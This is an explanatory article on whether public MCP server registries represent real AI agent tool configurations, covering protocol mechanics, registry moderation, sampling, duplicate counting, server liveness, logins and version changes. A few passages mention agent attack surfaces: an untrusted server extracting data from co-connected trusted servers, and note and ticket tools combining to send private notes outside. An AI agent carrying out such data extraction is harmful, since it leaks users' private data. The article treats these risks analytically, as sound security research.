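# Public MCP server registries as a sample of real agent tool configurations

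## Servers, registries and tool configurations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and in December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A developer who wants agents to query a database or send email can write a small program, called an MCP server, that offers those actions to any application supporting the protocol. Two of the protocol's lead maintainers counted more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*).

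Public registries list tens of thousands of MCP servers. Deployed agents are much harder to observe, because the files that define their tools are mostly on private laptops and company systems. Researchers who want to know what agents can do have therefore turned to the registries, and builders of agent benchmarks take tools from them. This raises the question of whether results from agents tested with registry tools hold for the agents people run.

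### From configuration file to tool call

The host is the application that runs the agent, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A tool is one function that a server offers, for instance reading a file or creating a support ticket. As the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the architecture, the host creates a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. Users or administrators choose the servers by writing them into a configuration file. An invented example with two servers:

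```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/notes-server", "/Users/ana/Notes"]
    },
    "tickets": {
      "url": "ADDRESS-OF-THE-TICKET-SERVICE"
    }
  }
}
```

The "notes" entry is a local server. When the host starts, it runs `npx`, which fetches and launches packages from npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The `-y` skips the installation prompt, and the last argument names the folder that the server can access. The Model Context Protocol maintainers use the same pattern in their setup guide and warn that such a server runs with the permissions of the user's account, so the server's code has to enforce the one-folder limit. The "tickets" entry is a remote server that its operator runs elsewhere, so the user doesn't install anything.

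After the host launches the local program or contacts the remote address, the client and server have traditionally begun with a handshake. The client sends an `initialize` request with its protocol version and the features it supports, the server replies with its own, and the client confirms. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the specification of July 28, 2026 removed this handshake, and each request now includes the protocol version and the client's features. Servers must also answer a new discovery call, `server/discover`, though clients don't have to make it.

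Servers have been slow to adopt the stateless revision of the protocol. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent both the old and the new opening request to 1,000 randomly chosen remote servers from the official registry. Among the servers whose responses showed a protocol version, 79.7% answered only the old handshake in October 2026 and 72.9% in November. A survey that tests servers with only the old handshake therefore still reaches most of them, but it misses those that support only the new version, which were 26 of the 1,000 in November.

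Next the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns one entry for each tool. For the notes server, one entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Permanently delete one note from the notes folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string", "description": "Path of the note" }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
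  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The input schema defines the arguments a call must contain. The four annotations are optional safety hints that indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating the same call has any further effect, and whether it deals with systems outside a closed domain. In March the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers suggested that a host might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but request confirmation before running a destructive one. However, the server's author writes the hints, and the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to distrust the hints unless they trust the server. The specification also lets a server change its tool list over time and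 return different tools to callers with different authorization, so a researcher without an account can receive a shorter list than a logged-in customer.

The host combines the lists from all its servers with its own built-in tools and sends them to the model along with the conversation. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) traces this process in four hosts, including Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cursor. The model selects a tool and fills in the arguments. The host then sends the call to the right server as a `tools/call` request and returns the result to the model. By default, the host asks the user to confirm each call. Users can turn on an auto-run mode, which covers selected tools in some hosts and all tools in others.

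A tool configuration is the full set of servers, tools and permissions that one deployed agent has. In the example, it includes the two servers, the built-in tools, the folder in the last argument and the auto-run setting. The notes server's registry entry doesn't show Ana's folder or whether she confirms deletions.

Researchers surveying MCP servers can often download a local server's package and read the code. With a remote server, they can only examine its responses, often after logging in. The operator can also change a remote server's tools for every user at once.

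### Who may publish, and who checks

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and is still in preview. The timeline that Soria Parra and Delimarsky published in November 2026 lists no general release. Each registry entry gives a server's name, a description, launch instructions and the package or web address where a host can find it, but the registry doesn't store the code itself. To learn which tools a server offers, a researcher usually has to start it, read its source code or take a tool list from another directory.

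Anyone who controls a GitHub account or an internet domain can publish to the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry, according to its documentation. Publishers prove that control through GitHub or the domain, and the entry's name must match the account or domain, which establishes who published it. They must also make the package publicly installable or the remote address publicly reachable. The registry's maintainers leave security scanning of the code to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy the official data.

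The registry's maintainers moderate servers after publication. At launch, they said that users would flag bad servers and maintainers would then block them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not function. They keep buggy servers, servers with security vulnerabilities and servers that duplicate what others do, and they tell users of the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation." When the maintainers wrote Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, publishers could not delete their own entries. Each update adds a new version beside the old one. Abandoned projects can therefore stay on the list, one server can have many records, and ten near-copies of a popular tool count ten times unless researchers merge them.

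The maintainers of the official registry built it mainly for marketplaces and other directories, and do not intend hosts to read it directly. These intermediaries can add ratings or make their own selection before hosts read the result, so a user who finds servers in the intended way may never see the full official list.

Among the private directories, Smithery hosts server files itself, while PulseMCP and MCP.so mainly index code hosted on GitHub or elsewhere, though MCP.so also offers hosting. Users can submit servers to all three. Li and Gao judged vetting weak across the registries they studied. They found, for example, that a listing can keep pointing to a GitHub name its owner has given up, so an attacker can claim the name and take over the listing. Glama, another large directory, publishes tool lists for individual servers. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) copied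 those lists into a dataset that links servers to the projects using them. They stored the copied lists separately from those they obtained by contacting servers.

People also keep lists by hand, many of them on GitHub. Brethof AI's *awesome-mcp-servers* has 95 entries, labeled by publisher and by what each server can change, and its editors checked every link in October 2026. The website MCP Servers is far larger, takes submissions and carries sponsored entries. Some companies run stricter directories. Anthropic reviews submissions to its own directory for safety, security and compatibility, both at entry and afterwards, and GitHub has a registry that features servers from companies such as HashiCorp. Two surveys of MCP servers on the same day could get quite different results just because one used the official registry and the other used a reviewed directory.

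### Population, frame and unit

In survey sampling, the target population is the set researchers want to draw conclusions about, here the tool configurations of deployed agents. The sampling frame is the list they draw from. The sampling unit is what each draw selects, such as a registry entry, a server or a single tool. If every entry in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, the result is a probability sample.

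The study by Wang and colleagues is a good example because they document each step. They began with the 49,562 records in an October 24, 2026 snapshot of the official registry. They kept entries marked as active and as the latest version, with a usable remote address, which left 31,326. After setting aside 50 for a pilot, they drew 1,000 at random, so each remaining entry had about a 3.2% chance of being drawn. They kept every drawn entry in the results, including those that required a login or did not respond.

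The November figure of 72.9% has a 95% interval of 69.0% to 76.4%, assuming that entries are independent. But many entries share an operator. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole internet domains instead of single entries, the interval widened to 59.2% to 82.4%. One domain accounted for 16 of the 27 servers that visibly added the new protocol version during the month.

Random selection supports conclusions about the sampling frame, which is active registry entries with a public web address, but not about the agents in use. Drawing 10,000 entries would make the estimate more precise without making the frame more representative of those agents. The units also differ, since the population consists of configurations, each a bundle of servers with permissions, while the frame lists servers individually.

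Some real configurations are public because developers store them in open GitHub repositories. Tounoussi and colleagues extracted 9,200 server declarations from such files. This source is closer to the target population, but it leaves out developers who keep their files private. A declaration also shows only that a project set up a server, not that an agent ever called it.

### Six assumptions

The usual inference from registries to practice is that if a certain share of published servers let an agent do something, such as run shell commands, then about the same share of the tools in real configurations do too. One working server is enough to show that agents can obtain a tool for deleting files, but the claim about shares rests on six assumptions, as does any safety test that treats a sample from a registry as typical of real use.

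1. The list covers the servers in use. Tounoussi and colleagues could match 5,975 of their 9,200 declarations to a server they had found through directories, package registries or code search. The remaining 35% may include private servers, but also public ones that the matching procedure missed, and the authors have not yet measured how accurate that procedure is.

2. Listed servers run and stay the same. An entry can outlive the program it points to. A server that worked on the day of the survey can also offer different tools a month later, particularly if it is remote.

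3. Researchers can classify correctly what servers advertise. They sort tools largely by name, description and input schema, all written by the server's author. A tool named `manage_record` might only look up a record, or it might delete one.

4. Published shares match shares of use. Let x be 1 for a server with a shell tool and 0 for any other, and let u be the number of deployed configurations that contain the server. The published share p counts each server once, while the share of use q counts it u times. The gap between them is q − p = cov(u, x) / mean(u), where cov is the covariance across servers. The shares agree only if servers with shell tools are, on average, as popular as the rest. Suppose that 10 of 100 servers have a shell tool and that those 10 account for 60 of 200 installations. The published share is then 10% and the share of use 30%. No MCP registry publishes usage figures,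 according to AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, so researchers have to estimate u from substitutes such as package downloads.

5. Single servers stand for combinations. In the invented configuration, the notes server can read private text and the ticket server can pass text to an outside company. An agent with both can send Ana's notes out of the house, a risk that neither registry entry shows by itself. Li and Gao cite earlier work in which an untrusted server extracted data from an application that was connected to trusted servers at the same time.

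6. Public tools resemble private ones. The official registry excludes servers on private networks and in private package registries, and its maintainers recommend that organizations with such servers host a registry of their own. AWS (2026) made a product for this purpose generally available in August, a private catalog of an organization's agents, tools and MCP servers. A company's server for payroll or customer records would normally appear only in a catalog of that kind, which outside researchers cannot sample.

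## Which servers the surveys count

Totals in surveys of MCP servers range from 1,899 to 78,302. The data run from early 2025 to August 2026, so growth explains some of the range, but not all of it. Li and Gao counted 67,057 servers in June and July 2025. In the following weeks, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) counted only 8,060 in six registries, four of which Li and Gao had also used.

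Most of that gap comes from the counting rules. Li and Gao added up the listings in each registry and do not describe merging duplicates across registries, so a server with three listings can be counted three times. Guo and colleagues started with 47,426 server listings from six registries. They merged listings that seemed to describe the same project, which left 16,950, and then removed projects they considered invalid or of low value, which left 8,060.

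Hasan and colleagues (2025) covered the fewest servers, examining 1,899 for security and maintenance problems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes their work as the first large-scale study of MCP servers. Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini (2026), in *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, searched only GitHub and kept 2,297 projects whose files contained evidence of MCP code. Tounoussi and colleagues searched much more widely for their MCP-Eco dataset and kept all 78,302 candidates, but they have not yet measured how many are really MCP servers.

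Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, started with nearly as many candidates (73,338) but kept only 19,388. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted every server in the official registry twice, 39 days apart.

| Survey | Date of data | Sources and filters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 2025 | Static analysis of server code | 1,899 servers |
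| Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | MCP.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, PulseMCP, Smithery and npm; npm packages only if they depend on an MCP development kit | 67,057 listings |
| Guo and colleagues | July–September 2025 | MCP.so, MCP Market, PulseMCP, Smithery, MCP Servers and Cursor Directory; no duplicates, placeholders, templates, unchanged forks or abandoned projects | 8,401 projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients) |
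| Toeppe and colleagues | To October 2025 | GitHub search; recent activity and evidence of MCP code | 2,297 projects, including clients |
| Stein | October 2025 and February 2026 | GitHub and Smithery; at least one star, a language-model check, tools named in the README or description | 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Five directories, six package registries and code search; one record per repository address | 78,302 candidate projects |
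| Afsar | July 14, 2026 | Official registry; no quality filter | 16,548 servers |
| Afsar | August 22, 2026 | Official registry; no quality filter | 24,135 servers |

Guo and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent totals. The introduction gives 17,630 raw entries and 8,656 valid ones, while the breakdown by registry gives 17,313 and 8,401. The second pair is safer to use because the counts for each registry add up to those totals.

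A survey can also count running copies instead of listings. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found more than 21,000 server instances on the public internet. If fifty companies each put a copy of the same program online, that counts as fifty instances, though the program may have only one registry entry.

### What Stein's filters remove

Stein searched GitHub for repositories with the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README. A project described only as a "Model Context Protocol integration" would not match. Stein added servers from Smithery and from two popular lists, though everything on the lists was already in the other two sources. Stein left out the official registry because it was about a tenth the size of Smithery in February 2026. The filters then removed 74% of the candidates. Stein reports only this combined figure, so each filter's effect is unknown.

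**At least one GitHub star.** A star is a public bookmark that any GitHub user can give a repository. This filter removes unstarred repositories, including class exercises and abandoned experiments, but also new servers and those that a company publishes for a few customers. The filter is a weak test of quality because developers can star their own work. Higher thresholds remove far more. Of the 78,302 candidates in MCP-Eco, only 13,966 were GitHub projects with ten stars or more.

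Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify each project from its README as either an actual server with tools or just documentation, links or references to servers. This removes the tutorials and link collections that a keyword search inevitably picks up. When Toeppe and colleagues checked 170 of their own search results by hand, the false matches included templates with placeholder code and projects for the Minecraft Coder Pack, also abbreviated MCP. But Stein's classification didn't use the code, so it could accept a project whose README describes planned tools as if they existed, or reject a working server with a one-line README.

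Counting only servers that name their tools in the README or description excludes those that document their tools on a separate website and those that build their tool list at startup, for example from the specification of a web service. Such servers can be large and well maintained. Reading the code instead also misses some servers. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) could extract tools from only 4,962 of 7,508 server repositories.

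The 19,388 servers that remain are therefore mostly open-source projects that have drawn some public attention and have a descriptive README. A company's remote server could enter the dataset only through Smithery if the company had not published its code. For servers created before October 2025, Stein used the README as it stood on October 1 of that year, so any tools their developers added later are missing.

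### How much the registries overlap

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the servers listed by MCP.so, PulseMCP and Glama, and found 862 on all three and 3,494 only on MCP.so. (This is a different team from the one that tested 1,000 remote servers in October and November.) The paper dates the data to March 27 without giving a year, but the numbers fit 2025. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists 4,774 servers on MCP.so, 3,356 on Glama and 3,164 on PulseMCP as of March 27, 2025.

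If both teams saw the same lists, about 73% of the servers on MCP.so were on neither of the other two directories. MCP.so was the largest of the three, but it would still have lacked at least 2,000 servers that the others listed. A survey of any one directory at that time would have missed a large share of the public servers.

Low overlap also suggests that some servers were in no directory. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose two directories each list 1,000 servers and have 250 in common. The first contains a quarter of the second's servers. If the directories found their servers independently, the first should also contain about a quarter of all servers, so the total would be about 4,000. Real directories are not independent, because popular servers get into all of them and some directories copy others. This increases the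 overlap and makes the estimate too low. Missing or mistyped GitHub addresses raise the estimate, because researchers then fail to recognize the same server in two lists. The comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues therefore shows that each directory was incomplete, but it can't give a reliable total.

By late summer 2025, MCP.so covered much more of what its competitors listed. It held 7,489 (89%) of the 8,401 valid projects that Guo and colleagues found. However, that total includes only projects from six directories, and the filters favored projects with public source code. Remote services without public code could be missing from all six.

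Guo and colleagues also give two figures for the share of projects in more than one directory, 41.9% and 32.3%. Both look too low, because their 8,060 valid servers had 19,346 listings, an average of 2.4 each. If 41.9% were in more than one directory and 6.9% were in four or more, as they report, the average could be at most about 2.0. A survey that adds up directory listings without removing duplicates will therefore count each server more than twice on average.

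### Duplicates, forks, copied code and abandoned projects

A duplicate listing is a second entry for the same server. Researchers can usually find duplicates by comparing repository addresses or package names. Li and Gao noticed that some of their listings linked to the same repository. They also found 1,379 dead links across the four directories they checked. The share of listings with dead links ranged from 0.14% to 6.75%, depending on the directory.

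A fork is a copy of a repository that GitHub links to the original. Guo et al. and Toeppe et al. dropped unchanged forks but kept modified ones, which makes sense because a developer may fork a server to add a tool.

Copied code is harder to find when someone pastes it into a new repository, because no link leads back to the source. Kim and colleagues looked for it in 7,508 server repositories from MCP.so, MCP Servers and MCP Market. They compared repositories in pairs and left out pairs by the same developer. One of their measures was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct code tokens (words and symbols) that two repositories share, divided by the number that appear in either:

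J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Their other measure, ssdeep, detects long stretches of unchanged code. High scores can also come from standard code that many projects include, so the team read 20 pairs from each of five similarity ranges. Real copies made up 12 of the 20 pairs in the top Jaccard range and 17 of the 20 in the top ssdeep range.

These are the 60% and 85% clone rates in the paper's abstract. They are shares of the pairs in the top ranges, not of all servers, and those ranges contained only 758 and 517 of about 29 million pairs. The high-scoring pairs involved at most 764 of 8,861 repositories, or about 9%. The 8,861 include collections of agent "skills", which are packages of written instructions. Copying could be more widespread, since 5 of the 20 pairs sampled from the middle Jaccard range were also copies, and that range held 107,481 pairs. With a sample of 20, the share of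 copies there could be from 11% to 47%.

Afsar found no sign of copying in the tool descriptions of 195 servers drawn from the official registry. No two tools from different servers had closely similar names and descriptions. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because a developer can copy code and rewrite the descriptions. The sample was also small for detecting copying. It contained about 18,900 pairs of servers, and if pairs in the top Jaccard range were as common there as in Kim and colleagues' data, the expected number of such pairs would be only 0.5.

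A few developers can also account for a large share of the tools counted without copying from anyone. In Kim and colleagues' data, ten developers owned 2.6% of the server repositories and 27.6% of the tools.

Surveys usually identify abandoned projects by the date of the last change to their code. Guo and colleagues set the limit at twelve months without a change, and Toeppe and colleagues at nine. These limits could identify few abandoned MCP servers in 2025, because MCP was released only in November 2024. When Guo and colleagues finished collecting in September 2025, no MCP server could have been inactive for a year. Yet they report that 21.9% of their valid servers had been inactive that long, which also conflicts with their own twelve-month limit. Some of those repositories may have had nothing to do with MCP, or the dates may be wrong.

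Their conclusion that more than half of listed projects are "placeholders, forks, or abandoned projects" is therefore weak evidence about abandonment in particular. The date of the last change is also a poor guide to whether people still use a server. A small server that converts units may need no changes for years, and people can keep a server in their configurations long after its developer stops maintaining it.

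### Three hard cases

The differences between the surveys are easiest to see when it is unclear what counts as one server. The table applies each survey's rules to a repository with ten separate servers, a server listed in five registries, and a template with no working tools.

| Survey | Ten servers in one repository | One server in five registries | Empty template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | One per listing, so up to ten or more | Up to five | Counts if listed |
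| Guo and colleagues | Usually one | One | Does not count |
| Stein | One | One | Does not count, unless the README names tools |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | One | One | Can count |
| Afsar | Up to ten | One, if the official registry is among the five | Counts if published |

The right count depends on its purpose. Someone looking for security flaws might treat the ten servers as one project, since they probably share code and a maintainer. For a study of agents' tools, it is better to count all ten, because a user can add each server to a configuration separately. By the same reasoning, the server with five listings should count once and the template not at all. None of the surveys counts all three cases this way.

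If researchers treat the ten-server repository as one server, a file tool from one program and an email tool from another also appear to come together, even though a user may have installed only one of the programs.

### More remote servers

The official registry grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers between July 14 and August 22, 2026, or by about 195 a day. Afsar grouped them by how their publishers said users could run them:

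| Hosting type | July 14 | August 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Local package only | 8,340 (50.4%) | 10,530 (43.6%) |
| Remote only | 7,057 (42.6%) | 12,004 (49.7%) |
| Both | 852 (5.1%) | 1,224 (5.1%) |
| Neither stated | 299 (1.8%) | 377 (1.6%) |

Remote-only servers made up about 65% of the net increase and overtook local packages in 39 days. Afsar notes that two snapshots are too few to establish a trend. The other Wang team's October snapshot had 31,326 active entries with a usable remote address, compared with 13,228 servers that offered remote access in August. The growth therefore seems to have continued, although the two studies applied different rules.

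This shift makes surveys of source code less representative of the registry, because operators of remote servers don't have to publish their code. The number of servers that researchers can install from npm and run locally rose from 5,804 to 7,414 between the two snapshots, but their share of the registry fell from 35.1% to 30.7%. Results from that group are weak evidence about remote servers, which may differ in what they do and who runs them.

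### Servers written with AI help

AI coding agents have made servers much easier to produce. Among the new servers in Stein's dataset, the share with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its GitHub repository had any of four signs: a line crediting an AI tool as co-author of a change, a configuration file for a coding agent, contributions from a known AI account, or mentions of an AI tool in developers' messages. For the trend, Stein counted only signs from a repository's first 30 days, so that a project whose developers adopted AI later would not count as AI-assisted from the start.

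The method misses developers who paste code from a chat window, and it doesn't distinguish servers written entirely by an agent from those where an agent corrected one line. Some of the rise may also reflect the spread of coding agents that sign their work automatically.

Stein compared the method with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on the READMEs of 197 repositories. Pangram flagged 85, Stein's method flagged 55, and they overlapped on only 24. The two methods agreed on 53% of repositories, the rate expected by chance if the methods were unrelated. The comparison therefore doesn't support the labels for individual servers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong either, since a person can write the README for a program that an agent coded, or vice versa.

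If servers take little effort to write, a rise in listings is weaker evidence that people want more servers. Counting tools instead of servers also gives AI-assisted servers more weight. In Stein's data they average 11.7 tools each, compared with 8.1 for the rest, so they make up 28% of the servers but 36% of the tools.

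## Whether a listed server runs and stays the same

Most surveys count a server from its listing, README or source code, without starting it. Afsar tested how many listed servers start, but only for local servers published on npm, which made up less than a third of the official registry.

### Starting 400 servers drawn at random

Afsar took the 7,258 active entries of this kind in the August 22 snapshot and drew 400 at random. A script launched each package once through `npx`, attempted the handshake and requested the tool list. It supplied no credentials, repaired nothing and called no tools. The results account for every server in the draw:

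| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed the handshake | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

All 7,258 entries had the same chance of selection, so 48.8% is an estimate for the whole group. Its 95% interval is:

0.4875 ± 1.96 × √(0.4875 × 0.5125 / 400) = 0.4875 ± 0.049

That is 43.9% to 53.6%, or about 3,200 to 3,900 of the 7,258 servers. Afsar published the random seed and all 400 outcomes, so others can redraw the sample and recount.

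Afsar concludes that roughly two in five entries in this group are inert, but some of the 150 failures may be servers that work for their users. The notes server in the invented configuration needs a folder as its last argument, and a server like that may quit at once without one. Afsar describes no step for filling in such arguments. A server that crashes because a key is missing could also be counted as a failed handshake if its error message doesn't mention the key. Each server got only one attempt, so a brief network fault counted as a failure. Afsar therefore treats 48.8% as a lower bound on the share that could ever start.

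Completing the handshake doesn't prove that a server is useful either. A weather server might list its tools without a key and then reject every call that lacks one. But none of the 2,766 tools from the 195 servers had a serious error in its input schema.

Broken servers inflate a survey's total, but they don't necessarily distort its shares. If 10% of the working servers and 10% of the broken ones have a shell tool, the share is 10% with or without the broken ones. Afsar's test can't show whether the two groups are alike, because a server that doesn't start can't list its tools. It makes sense to leave out broken servers when drawing conclusions about deployed agents, since users have little reason to keep them in a configuration. Leaving out servers that need credentials makes less sense, because a user with an account can enter the key.

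### The comparison with hand-picked servers

Afsar also ran the script on a curated set of 24 reference servers and popular community servers. Of these, 16 (66.7%) completed the handshake, a rate 17.9 percentage points higher than in the random draw. Afsar treats this gap as the size of the selection effect from curation.

With only 24 curated servers, the gap is suggestive but not firm. The 95% interval for the curated share alone is 46.7% to 82.0%, by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The interval for the gap is about −3 to +34 points. If the curated servers had the same 48.8% chance of starting as the others, there would still be about a 6% chance that 16 or more of the 24 would start.

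It is plausible that servers on curated lists fail less often, because people who compile such lists often try the servers first and drop the ones that fail. Only a test of a few hundred curated servers would show whether the effect is closer to 5 points or to 30.

### Repairing servers until they run

*MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of servers for research, instead tries to repair servers that don't start. It gathered 129,059 listings from eight directories and merged those with the same repository or very similar code, which left 56,053 distinct servers. An AI agent reads each server's code and writes a recipe for building it inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own software. If the build fails, the agent reads the error log, changes the recipe and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a retry limit. The server in the finished container must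 then run and answer basic requests, such as one for its tool list.

By December 25, 2025, 16,356 servers had passed, or 29.2% of the distinct ones. The next version used several agents, which also diagnosed and repaired faults that appeared only when a server was running. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 37,288 of 64,611 distinct servers (57.7%) now ran. The pool had grown by 15% in under seven months, while the number of running servers had more than doubled. The repair method probably improved, or the team had not yet tried every server in December. The servers themselves are unlikely to have become so much more reliable in that time.

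The 57.7% therefore depends on how much work the team put in as well as on the condition of the servers. The difference between 57.7% and Afsar's 48.8% doesn't measure the effect of repair, because MCPZoo uses other directories, merges near-copies and isn't limited to npm packages. Running the repair agents on the 205 servers in Afsar's sample that didn't complete the handshake would measure that effect directly.

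Afsar's single attempt estimates how often a listed package gives a user a server that responds when launched with no key or extra setup. It can't show how many of the failures are easy to fix. MCPZoo gives a minimum for how many published programs could run with enough work, but not how many run as published. MCPZoo is the better source for studying what tools do when an agent calls them because it has far more running servers, though some of them may never have run anywhere else.

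### Remote servers that stop answering

Researchers can't repair a remote server. If its operator switches it off, they can only record that it no longer answers.

Padilla looked for remote servers in eleven sources, including internet scanners, website certificate records and several MCP directories, and confirmed each one with a handshake. Padilla found 464 servers this way on July 21, 2026, but 193 of them (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla suggests several causes, such as temporary preview sites, developers' laptops going offline, and automated tests that start a server and then shut it down.

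Some of the loss may come from the search itself. Between July 18 and July 21, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, although the number of candidate addresses grew by only 13%. Across all four runs, Padilla confirmed 640 different servers. The last two runs found 489 of them, so the other 151 appeared only in the first two. Those first two runs together found at most 212 servers, so at least 71% of them were missing from both later runs. Either most of these servers last only a few days, or each run finds a different part of the population. The last run was on July 24, so it is unknown whether any of the 193 came back.

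Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the same 1,000 registry addresses twice. In October, 626 answered without credentials. After 31 days, 540 of those still did, 68 were unreachable, and 18 asked for a login or gave some other response. One host accounted for 46 of the 68 unreachable servers. Excluding that host, 22 of 580 (3.8%) were unreachable. Of the 86 servers that no longer answered as before, 78 were still listed in the registry at the same address.

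Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested 1,869 remote servers from Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% by the twelfth. They attribute most of the decline to failed deployments after updates.

| Study | Servers | Period | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 464, from internet scans and directories | 3 days | 41.6% missing |
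| Wang and colleagues | 626, from the official registry | 31 days | 10.9% unreachable |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,869, from Smithery | 11 weeks | Working share down from 72.7% to 52.0% |

The 41.6% figure should not be applied to registry entries, because internet scans also pick up short-lived servers that nobody meant to publish, while registry entries are listed deliberately. Wang and colleagues' result is the better guide to the official registry, though it covers only one month and one host's failure nearly tripled the loss.

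### Servers behind a login

Surveys can also miss working servers, because a remote server that handles a customer's email or invoices should refuse connections from anyone without an account, including researchers.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to find 28,715 candidate addresses. Handshake tests confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant access by logging in. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database with more than 5,000 records, left open by mistake.

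The share of servers that require a login varies widely by source. In October, Wang and colleagues tested a registry sample and were blocked from 29.2% of addresses because they lacked credentials. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) could reach 56 servers listed on Smithery. Of these, 53 required a login, and none provided its tool list without one. Smithery puts a shared login system in front of the servers it hosts, so individual developers may have had little say in requiring a login.

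Sohail found a lower share in the official registry, where 10 of 20 reachable servers required a login and 7 were open. The 29 addresses tried there are better treated as a small sample of unknown quality. The paper describes them as all the remote servers in the registry, but Afsar counted 7,909 in July 2026.

This selection can even produce a survey's main result. Padilla confirmed only servers that completed a handshake without credentials, which excludes those that require a login from the start. Padilla's finding that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth is therefore weak evidence of how common OAuth is among remote servers in general.

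A login requirement distorts the shares of different tools if it is more common for some tools than for others. Let s be the true share of servers that act on users' accounts, a the proportion of those that require a login, and b the proportion of all other servers that do. A survey without credentials then finds this share:

observed share = s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

Suppose that 40% of servers act on accounts, and that 90% of those require a login, compared with 10% of the rest. A survey that leaves out servers requiring a login would find that only 7% act on accounts. It would find the correct share only if both groups required logins at the same rate. That is unlikely, because a tool that sends email from someone's account has to identify that account, while a tool that looks up public documentation doesn't need one.

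Local servers have the same problem, but it can appear later. Only 13.3% of Afsar's sample visibly needed credentials to start, yet Liu and colleagues write that most MCP servers rely on private keys or outside services. Both can be right if many servers start without a key and check for one only when an agent calls a tool. A missing key would then not affect a survey of tool lists, but it would affect a test that calls the tools. Liu and colleagues removed key-dependent servers before building their test set of 123.

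Researchers can get past some logins by creating accounts, but this is slow and often fails. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,118 servers that seemed to let new client applications register automatically. After removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, they could fully test only 119. They couldn't get into another 316 because of strict company access controls. Those 316 may be more like the tools agents use at work than the open demonstrations are.

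Surveys of source code avoid part of the problem, because a reader can usually see a local server's tools in its code without a key. Such surveys don't help with remote services whose code is private.

### How much listed servers change

A server can also keep running but change what it offers. The official registry records only some of these changes, because its entries don't list a server's tools.

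Two sets of figures on how many servers change seem to conflict. Afsar cites results from 120 snapshots of the official registry over 89 days, covering 19,099 servers. Only 8.6% of the servers ever changed their description, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 51.1% of servers with several versions changed what they advertise, and that 40.6% did so silently.

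Kraishan downloaded the registry's full version history in August 2026. It contained 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one version. For these, Kraishan compared each version with the next and looked for changes in the description, packages and remote addresses. The percentages refer to the 8,900. The other 12,743 servers had a single version, so they had no recorded change. Including them gives much lower shares:

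| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 with several versions | Share of all 21,643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any advertised change | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| Silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| New description | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The figure to compare with 8.6% is therefore 15.0%, the share of all servers that changed their description. Kraishan's records cover eleven months and the snapshots only 89 days, which can explain much of the remaining difference. The registry also grew more than fivefold during those 89 days, which means many servers were in it for just a few weeks.

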